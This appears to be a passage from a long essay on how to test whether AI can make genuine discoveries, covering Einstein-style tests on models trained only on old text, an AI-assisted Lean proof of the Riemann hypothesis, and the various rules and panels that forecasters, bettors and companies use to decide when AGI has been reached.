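But the problems called for known methods, which were in the training text. Turning off the models' internet access made little difference. The physicists think this may be because the models had learned much of the literature and could reproduce formulas without looking them up, and they couldn't fully rule out that training data influenced the results. Astra's result is very good evidence that it can apply the physics it has learned to new cases, but much weaker evidence that it could have come up with the methods.

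In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This stops a model from finding the answer by its name, but the model could still recognise the idea, much as a physicist would recognise the equivalence principle in a riddle about a man in a sealed box who can't tell whether he is standing on Earth or accelerating through space.

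### The Einstein test

Training a model only on old text avoids most of these problems, because the model can't have been trained on a discovery made after the text was written. Demis Hassabis proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train a system on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said.

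General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time instead of a force between objects. A complete library of 1911 physics would already contain part of the groundwork for it, because Einstein had published two early steps by then. In 1907, while writing a review of his earlier work, he realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, and that acceleration and gravity might therefore be locally indistinguishable. He included this idea, the equivalence principle, in the review, and in a 1911 paper he used it to predict that gravity bends light.

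Einstein still faced a long search for the right equations. Zahavy describes how he and Grossmann had considered nearly correct ones by 1913 but rejected them, because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to find the error, while the mathematician David Hilbert was racing him to the answer. A machine that completed this search using only texts available in 1911 would have done something extraordinary, but Einstein's papers would have supplied the central idea. To test whether a machine could have that idea itself, the cutoff would have to come before the 1907 review.

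According to the Greek article *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test sets the bar for superintelligence, since Einstein was an exception among humans. He is right that AGI shouldn't require passing it. Passing could still be strong evidence of general ability, as could writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, but failing at either proves very little.

### Models that stop at a date

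Training an existing model on old books can't turn it into a vintage one. Hayk Grigorian, a student, trained small models on more than 7,000 books, legal documents and newspapers published in London between 1800 and 1875. *College student's "time travel" AI experiment accidentally outputs real 1834 history* quotes him as saying that further training an existing model such as GPT-2 wouldn't have removed what it had already learned, so he started from scratch.

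Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's early GPT models, have since done this on a much larger scale. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing talkie* that their model, talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They made a second version that can hold a conversation, using questions and answers extracted from reference works of the same period. Modern chat examples would have been easier to get, but they could also have taught the model modern facts.

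They also built a modern twin, a model of the same design trained on recent text. Comparing the two helps separate gaps caused by the age of the training text from gaps caused by the model's size. If both fail a logic puzzle, the old training text is probably not the cause.

Keeping later text out has still been a problem. A library may catalogue a novel under 1890 when the scanned copy is a 1965 edition with an introduction that mentions the Second World War. An archive may misdate a newspaper page. Among 260 billion tokens, a filter that removes 99.9% of such material could still miss a lot. Willison hopes the developers will release the training text, which is out of copyright in the United States. Until they do, outsiders can't search it for leaks.

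They can look for signs of leaks in the model's behaviour. A model assigns a probability p to any piece of text, and its surprise at that text, measured in bits, is

$$-\log_2 p$$

A model with no information from after 1930 should assign lower probabilities to headlines from 1936 than to headlines from 1926. The difference can be measured in bits of surprise, with about 10 bits for a headline with a probability of one in 1,000 and about 20 for one in a million. The twin can serve as the control, since it was trained on text about both years and would show whether the 1936 headlines were simply harder to predict. This test could detect that a model has information about a war or a president. It would be much less likely to detect one stray paragraph about relativity, which might be enough to spoil an Einstein test.

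### Asking a model from 1900 about quantum physics

Michael Hla's experiment with a vintage model is much closer to Hassabis's proposal. He trained the model, GPT-1900, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on physics texts and sample answers, and finally with reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts). Its questions present observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't account for, such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum of a glowing hot object, and radioactive decay. The model has to work out why the physics it learned fails to explain them.

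*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports that one version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation. A later version did better. The score is hard to interpret as evidence of discovery, because a model could do well on a task about contradictions without proposing a new idea. Explaining why an old theory fails is a real step in science, but Einstein's contribution in 1905 was to propose that light comes in packets of energy.

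*GPT-1905* describes a second model that Hla trained, with 3.29 billion parameters and about 40 billion tokens of text. The text stops just before Einstein's papers of 1905, so it includes Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity. That makes the model a better starting point for testing whether a machine could take the next step, because its training text includes more of the work Einstein could draw on.

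Both models are tiny by current standards. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 58 times as much text as talkie-1930 had and nearly 700 times as much as GPT-1900. Nobody can write more text from before 1900, but libraries could scan more of it. Adding German and French would help a great deal, since much of the physics of the time appeared in those languages. Only a success at finding relativity would tell us much, because a vintage model's failure may only show that the model is weak.

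### Hindsight in the question and the marking

A success would be convincing only if the tester hadn't given the answer away. Physicists in 1900 had many puzzles and didn't know which ones would overturn their theories. A tester who picks out the photoelectric effect has therefore done some of the discoverer's work, and one who asks the model to compare a falling lift with an accelerating one has done most of it.

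One remedy is to include puzzles that turned out to have ordinary explanations. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier correctly inferred that an unknown planet, Neptune, was pulling Uranus off its predicted path. Astronomers also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist, and explaining the discrepancy required a new theory of gravity. A model that answered "new physics" to everything would get Mercury right and Uranus wrong. The testers could also choose the discovery after the developers had finished designing the system. They could offer the results of any experiment that people could have run at the time of the discovery, but only if the model asked for it.

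Reinforcement learning can leak modern knowledge less visibly. If a developer rewards a vintage model whenever an answer comes closer to modern physics, the rewards guide it as in a game of "warmer, colder", even though it never reads a modern sentence. Twenty yes-or-no hints are enough to pick out one possibility from a million. The scoring in an Einstein test would have to reward things a scientist of the time could have judged, such as consistency and agreement with known measurements.

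Marking has the same difficulty. If a model writes 500 pages of speculation, a judge who knows general relativity will notice the paragraph that resembles it and may overlook the rest. Einstein and Grossmann's notes from 1912 and 1913 show why this would be misleading. A modern reader can recognize almost the right equations in them, but Einstein and Grossmann rejected those equations. A fair test would require the system to commit to one theory and defend it.

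The test could also compare the theory's predictions with measurements. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) describes how Einstein calculated that Mercury's orbit should turn by about 43 arcseconds more per century than Newton's theory predicted, which matched what astronomers had measured decades earlier, without adjusting anything to make it fit. The texts available to a model with a 1911 cutoff would include the measured discrepancy. If the model derived the same figure from its own equations, the verdict would depend much less on the judge's generosity.

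### Could a language model make the leap?

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models would fail the Einstein test however well it was designed. He starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Someone who knows that leaking pipes wet the floor and that this pipe is leaking can deduce that the floor will be wet. Someone who has seen many leaking pipes and wet floors can infer the general rule by induction. Someone who finds a wet floor can guess that a pipe is leaking. This is abduction, which means inventing a cause to explain a surprise.

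Zahavy argues that induction couldn't have produced general relativity because the data gave almost no reason to seek a new theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration equals its response to gravity, as Newton's theory assumed. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, seemed to explain it. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce. Deduction alone couldn't have produced the theory either, since it needs premises and can't supply them. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's premises.

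The remaining kind of reasoning is abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that Zahavy credits language models with the ordinary kind, such as when a doctor picks the disease that best fits the symptoms. He thinks they lack "manipulative" abduction, which invents a cause that nobody has yet put into words. Einstein did this by imagining what a falling person would feel. Zahavy argues that a model that has only read about falling has no such experience to work with. He suggests giving it an interactive simulated world, where it could cut a lift's cable and see what happens.

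Zahavy explains persuasively why Einstein's step was hard, but his evidence does not show that language models are "structurally incapable" of it. He says Einstein was motivated by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acted instantly at a distance, and Maxwell's electromagnetism, which worked through fields. Zahavy accepts that a model could find such contradictions by searching the literature, so it would have more than prediction errors to work with. The main clue was also in nineteenth-century mechanics textbooks, which stated that bodies of different weights fall at the same rate without explaining why.

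The argument that the leap needs a body rests mainly on Einstein's memories of how he thought. They are good evidence of how one person made the leap, but they can't show that no other route exists. Zahavy also says that the ARC grid puzzles require an abductive leap but lack learning by doing. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which came out two months after his paper, require a player to act to discover the rules. GPT-6 Astra's results on them count somewhat against him, although the games supply the world that Einstein had to imagine. A vintage model that reached the equivalence principle from text alone would refute him outright, but nobody has produced one.

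### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematicians can ask for a proof that doesn't exist yet, so they don't have to go back to 1911 to find an answer that is missing from the training text. But somebody still has to check that the proof doesn't already exist. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published.

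Later claims are much better. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their AI systems had solved nine of Erdős's open problems, including two that had been unsolved for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The systems wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

The most famous case came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It says that all the zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, apart from some simple ones at the negative even numbers. If so, the number of primes below x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x.

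Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, sets out four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recommended asking about any such code, eight days before the announcement. The answers, from Torres and from Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), are these:

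| Question | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean the same as the hypothesis? | Two tools matched it to the version already in Lean's standard library of mathematics |
| Does the code compile? | Yes, all 175,187 files |
| Does it prove that statement? | Yes, without unproven assumptions |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several independently written checkers accepted it |

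The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The proof is now very unlikely to be wrong.

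The certificate covers the original hypothesis but not the generalised version that Alpöge also claims. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December the institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize, and that its president, Martin Bridson, said its rules came from "a pre-AI era". Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet.

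### How much of the proof was Claude's?

As far as anyone knows, no correct proof of the hypothesis existed for Claude to have seen. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had privately shared a 940-page draft with colleagues months earlier, but nothing suggests that it reached Claude, and readers reported problems in it within hours of its release. The case therefore meets the condition on training exposure about as well as a case involving any modern model could. Claude had certainly seen the earlier mathematics that the proof builds on, which a human mathematician would also have needed to study. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

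Human help is the bigger complication. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. He planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the right place to try them. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His main example concerns a part of Stepanov's method, counting how many times a function is zero at a point, that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The ideas from the simplified setting led them to try a chain of transformations, called theta lifts, to do the same job, and Claude suggested its length. If this account is right, Claude contributed ideas as well as labour. However, the account comes from an Anthropic employee who greatly admired the result, and nobody has published a full record of the work.

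Quanta counted 377 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts the number at 706. Quanta reported that most came from a single prompt, which leaves a person much less room to supply the key idea. But by mid-November, many of the results still hadn't gone through the checks that Buzzard recommends.

People can also be mistaken about what a Lean check confirms. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down, and published a written proof with a Lean version. According to Torres, three mathematicians, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, found that the two don't correspond. The Lean version may be correct and still be no evidence for the written proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier-Stokes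 result on the same day as the Riemann proof, and it also needs care. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks that day's three results by how well people have digested them. Another result on fluid equations comes first, with a readable proof and a Lean version. The Navier-Stokes proof, which is readable but incomplete, comes second, and the Riemann proof comes last.

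These results make it very hard to argue that language models only repeat what they have read. They don't refute Zahavy, who limits his proposal to the physical sciences and had already accepted that models were mastering proof. Hassabis's test might also require the machine to find the problem itself, whereas here people had chosen the problem, stated it exactly and agreed that it was important long before the machine began.

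### A theory needs more than a proof

Physicists can also use mathematics to produce new results, some of which are easy to check. In early 2026, Andrew Strominger of Harvard and three other physicists gave OpenAI's models a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. One model proposed an answer and another proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, as Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports. Strominger had chosen a problem that people understood well enough to pose clearly.

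A new theory of nature, however, can be consistent and still describe a universe that isn't ours. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports his claim that it recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and a known formula for the entropy of black holes. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. Even if every calculation is right, matching known results is weaker evidence than predicting a new one.

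A tester can check a system's answer to a historical problem against later experiments, but the training text may already contain that answer. Setting an unsolved problem avoids this, though the tester then has to wait for the experiments. Einstein waited four years for astronomers to photograph the 1919 eclipse and measure how far the Sun bends starlight. String theorists have waited decades, and no experiment has yet shown whether they are right.

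## Who decides that AGI has been reached, and by what rule?

People who bet on AGI, forecast its date or write it into a contract need a timely verdict on whether it has been reached. That requires resolution criteria, which are the written rules for settling the question, and someone to apply them. Some criteria list the tasks years in advance, while others leave nearly everything to a committee.

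### Four conditions from 2020

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put one such question to Metaculus, a website whose users earn points for accurate forecasts. The original title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, didn't include the word "weakly". A single system has to meet four conditions:

1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was for text conversation.
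2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande dataset.
3. It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT (the American college admissions exam) from about 2015 to 2020. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems are fine if they are arguably distinct from the SAT's.
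4. It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. For example, in "The van couldn't overtake the tractor because it was too slow", "it" means the van. If "slow" becomes "fast", "it" means the tractor.

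The criteria describe all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, but the SAT mark is defined as a score that three out of four students miss.

The system must also be "unified", meaning that it could, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. This excludes a set of separate programs with a selector that picks one for each task, but not a model trained specifically for these four tasks, which could discuss its answers and still be good at little else.

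The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes much later.

### Which conditions still work

The Loebner contest stopped after 2019, so someone now has to judge which systems would have won it. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Loebner condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics are now too easy to show differences between the leading models.

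In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted every condition except the Atari game as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The criteria require one system to meet all the conditions, but his use of three different models may not matter much, because a newer model could probably match all three results.

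The limit on SAT exams is a bigger problem. Past papers and worked solutions are widely available online, so a leading model has very probably seen more than ten, but only its developer could check. A developer could filter them out and train a new model, but that would be enormously expensive just to settle a forecasting question. Read strictly, this condition probably disqualifies nearly every current model, however good it is at mathematics.

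Montezuma's Revenge is still a usable test. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games make it plausible that a current model could pass, but developers have little reason to run a test on a game from the 1980s. The rule limits only hours of play, so it allows a model to have read any number of guides to the game beforehand.

### The stricter Metaculus question

Metaculus also asks when the first "general AI system" will arrive. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, gives its criteria. Again one unified system has to do everything, but this time the tasks only have to be possible for at least some humans:

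1. Pass a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine.
2. Control suitable robotic hardware well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
3. Average 90% on a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, now usually called MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject.
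4. Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only the first answer to each.

MMLU and APPS have been public for years, so high scores on them are weak evidence of generality. Whether a system meets the minimum score in every subject also depends on the accuracy of the answer key. If more than a quarter of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would fail.

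The Turing test has become awkward to apply because developers train commercial chatbots to say that they are AI and to refuse certain requests. A judge could identify a chatbot by asking for something it always refuses. For a chatbot to pass, its developer would have to build a version that pretends to be human, which would not make it more intelligent.

The model car condition has held up best. But it makes the date of AGI depend on robotics, so a system that could do every office job might still not count as AGI.

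This question can resolve by a demonstration, a statement from the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts he picks, whichever comes first. Two of these three voters could therefore settle it. Greg Brockman's remarks in September 2026 wouldn't resolve the question, because he didn't claim that Astra meets its criteria.

On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For the first general AI system, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

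The earlier range began a month before the forecast. Some users may not have updated their forecasts, but a past date can also be a reasonable answer. If the judges decide in 2028 that a model announced in summer 2026 met the criteria, the question will resolve to summer 2026.

### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

Marcus and Brundage rely much more on judges. Their bet, which they published on 30 December 2024, is about whether AI systems can do at least eight of these tasks by the end of 2027:

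1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, including about what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as long and as good as those in the New York Times, without obvious inventions.
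4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without just joining existing libraries together.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
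8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

They describe four of the tasks as ones an ordinary adult might manage, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. A system that did the first six would still need to do two of the last four. The proofs look like the easiest of those, because AI systems have already written a lot of mathematics in Lean. The bet could then depend on whether a system can also write the book or the screenplay, or make the discovery.

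The judges might have to decide questions that the text of the bet doesn't settle, such as whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a "scientific discovery" and whether Levent Alpöge's six weeks of work with Claude count as little human involvement.

The two men have to agree on the judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. This avoids the conflict of interest in Caplan and Barnett's bet, where one of the bettors marks the exams. The judges may also count a task that nobody has attempted, if they think AI could do it at modest cost. So a task can't delay the verdict merely because no company cares about it, as Montezuma's Revenge may be doing at Metaculus. But the judges would then be ruling on something they had never seen a machine do.

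The tasks mustn't need ten completely separate systems, and the judges decide how much tailoring is too much.

The bet has no general rule about repeated success. Only the tasks on novels and programs include the word "reliably", and neither task gives a success rate. For the task on proofs, a footnote suggests 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. These papers may cite only results that are already in formal libraries or that take a limited amount of extra reading to reach.

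The odds are 10:1, with Marcus staking $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. Both men have promised to donate their stakes to charity whoever wins, so the result only determines who picks the charities for the whole $22,000. This makes the odds a much weaker sign of Brundage's beliefs than they would be in an ordinary bet, where somebody would take his side only if he thought his chance of winning was at least 10/11, or about 91%. The announcement says the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, but that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

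Others were much less confident than Brundage. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave him a 17% chance of winning.

### A judge who sets the work

The tasks in the bet have been public since 2024, so developers can prepare for them. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which keeps the task secret until the test begins.

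The subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, has a computer with internet access and software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

He objects to fixed test sets because developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly, and because each set covers only a small part of intelligence. He also thinks Turing's original version rewards the wrong thing. In the Loebner contest, he writes, programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

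An undisclosed job is much harder to practise for than a published benchmark. Several days of training and feedback would also show whether the system remembers what its supervisor told it days earlier, which most exams can't test. Because people do the same work under the same conditions, their results can set the pass mark.

Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system must do, though, and one job is poor evidence of generality. Suppose a system can do 70% of all remote jobs as well as a skilled person. If the judge picks one at random, it has a 70% chance of passing. If it has to succeed at ten jobs picked independently, its chance is

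$$0.7^{10} \approx 3\%$$

The number of jobs could therefore matter more than anything about the system. The number of people the AI competes with matters too. If it competes with a single, equally good call-centre operator, it will do worse about half the time by chance.

A fixed set also makes results comparable. If one judge sets call-centre work and another sets bookkeeping, nobody can tell whether the system that passed was better or had the easier job. A judge can also choose a job to get a particular result. And each job is useful as a test only once, because developers can build practice call centres once they hear about the first test.

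Organisers could keep most of the benefit by writing a few hundred jobs in advance, sealing the list and drawing ten at random on the day. That would cost far more than an ordinary benchmark, because every job takes several days and several skilled people. Ng expects a test to help even if every system fails, because he thinks failure would reduce hype about AGI and make a bubble less likely.

### AGI as a term in a contract

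For almost seven years, AGI had a legal definition in the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that their 2019 contract, made public as an exhibit in the Musk v. Altman trial, defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is almost identical to the one in OpenAI's charter and has the same gaps.

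Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that AGI had been reached, as Fortune (2025) explains. OpenAI stood to gain from that decision because Microsoft would then lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial threshold as well. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information about a 2023 agreement under which AGI would be reached only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

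Profits are easier to check than general intelligence, but the reported wording concerns the ability to generate profits, which someone still has to estimate. Profit also doesn't measure generality. A very popular but narrow product could earn $100 billion, and a fully general system could earn nothing if its owner gave it away.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies hadn't said who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or even what AGI meant. On the published terms, the panel could reject a premature declaration, but it couldn't act if OpenAI delayed making one.

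In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) published terms that make no mention of AGI or the panel:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
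| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Access to OpenAI's models through its API | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. That seems right, since the agreement now relies on dates instead of a verdict on AGI, and both companies can check a date without agreeing on what intelligence is.

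Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era at OpenAI's press briefing on 3 September. When one of them asked whether this was an official declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a concept about the company's mission or spirit. About a week earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI but by the end of 2026 would have an internal system he would call AGI. Around the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that the company was 80% of the way to AGI.

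Under the October 2025 terms, a declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel and could have ended the payments to Microsoft. By September 2026, a declaration had no effect on the contract, and the executives didn't need to agree on whether AGI had been reached.

### When most of a panel agrees

The Forecasting Research Institute also relies on a panel, but it publishes its definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, with human performance in 2025 as the baseline. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

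This is a very high bar, because the answer is "no" if the best tenth of professionals still do better in even one occupation. The limit on cost also means that AGI could be reached without any new ability if computing became cheaper.

The institute asked its LEAP panel whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% probability. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

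People often quote 2050 without the "if". With the 80% included, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if we draw a straight line between the two later figures. This estimate is rough, because medians from a group don't combine exactly, but the difference of about seven years comes entirely from reading the same answers differently.

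A majority vote gives a clear result even when the definition is hard to apply. No one will test a system in every occupation, so the panelists would have to judge from partial evidence. But under this rule they are forecasting when most of the panel will accept that a system meets the definition, which may be later than when it does. A panelist might think that a system will probably meet the definition in 2040 but that most colleagues will not accept this until 2043. The correct answer to the institute's question would then be 2043.

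*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises a related problem with another question, which asked what share of the panelists would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030. A prediction that 23% of them will choose one description doesn't mean that the description has a 23% chance of being true. The institute later reworded its report.

An earlier tournament run by the institute relied on a single judge, asking when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. In 2022, experts put the chance that he would do so by 2050 at 45.5%, while superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) put it at 20.5%. Using one judge is even simpler than using a majority, but it makes the forecast depend on one man's views and on whether he is alive and willing to answer.

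### Can a claimant engineer the verdict?

The framework that Aguilera Briones proposes for judging AGI claims separates the quality of a rule from the position of the people behind it. He rates a definition low, partial or high on five questions:

1. Could competent evaluators agree on whether a system has passed?
2. Does it fix a broad range of tasks before the results are known, or require the system to cope with conditions it wasn't prepared for?
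3. Does it say whether the system must set its own goals?
4. Does it specify the standard or the comparison group?
5. Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

He doesn't add up the ratings, because a total could hide a serious fault. Next to them he records who wrote the rule, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it or hear an appeal, and who may change it. Part of this record for the rules above would look like this:

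| Rule | Author | Who declares a pass | Stated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | A user of the site | The developer, unless there is a public demonstration | Vote by the author and two experts he picks |
| Marcus and Brundage's bet | The bettors | Judges both men accept | None |
| Turing-AGI Test | Ng | The judge, presumably | None |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, October 2025 | The companies | OpenAI | Expert panel |
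| LEAP | The institute | Most of the panelists | None |

Aguilera Briones argues that claimants can get the verdict they want by choosing the benchmark, even if all the results they report are true. Suppose a company may pick any three of the ten domains scored in *A Definition of AGI* and needs an average of 90% to pass. If it picks reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, GPT-5 passes with 97%. A critic who picks long-term memory storage, speed and visual processing can report an average of 23% for the same model.

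GPT-5 passes on only two of the 120 possible choices of three domains. A tester who chose at random would therefore almost always fail it, but OpenAI needs to find only one favourable choice.

It stops holding as the test gets broader. The best selection of four domains still reaches exactly 90%, but the best selection of five reaches 84% and the best of six reaches 77%, so no choice of five or six domains can produce a pass. This is a good argument for his requirement that a rule fix a broad range of tasks in advance. An independent author therefore matters less when the test is very broad, although whoever writes the list of domains can still leave out the ones where a system is weak.

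The example also shows that critics can choose a rule that produces a "no", and they may have interests too. Microsoft stood to lose rights if a panel verified AGI. Aguilera Briones accepts that an interest doesn't make a rule false, and he records interests in his audit without inferring motives from them. For a company's claim, the most useful entry in the audit may be the date the company chose its test, because a company that announces its benchmark before training the model can't pick it based on the model's score.

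### How far the rule moves the date

Even without any bias, the choice of rule has a large effect on when people expect AGI. Longterm Wiki preserves a Metaculus forecast from March 2026, and copies from October 2025 and October 2026 show both questions on the same day:

| Forecast from | Rule | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2027 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus, first general AI system | June 2033 |
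| March 2026 | Metaculus, first general AI system | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree | 2050, if before 2100 |
| October 2026 | Metaculus, weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| October 2026 | Metaculus, first general AI system | November 2030 |

In October 2026, the two Metaculus medians were a little over three years apart. A year earlier, the gap was more than five and a half years. The 2026 medians were from the same day and probably included forecasts from many of the same people, so most of the gap between them must come from differences in the rules.

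The date for the stricter question moved forward by about two years and seven months during that year, while the date for weakly general AI moved by only six weeks. The year's rapid progress probably had little effect on the second date because forecasters already thought AI could do most of the tasks, and were mainly guessing when somebody would run the Atari test and how the judges would treat the SAT limit.

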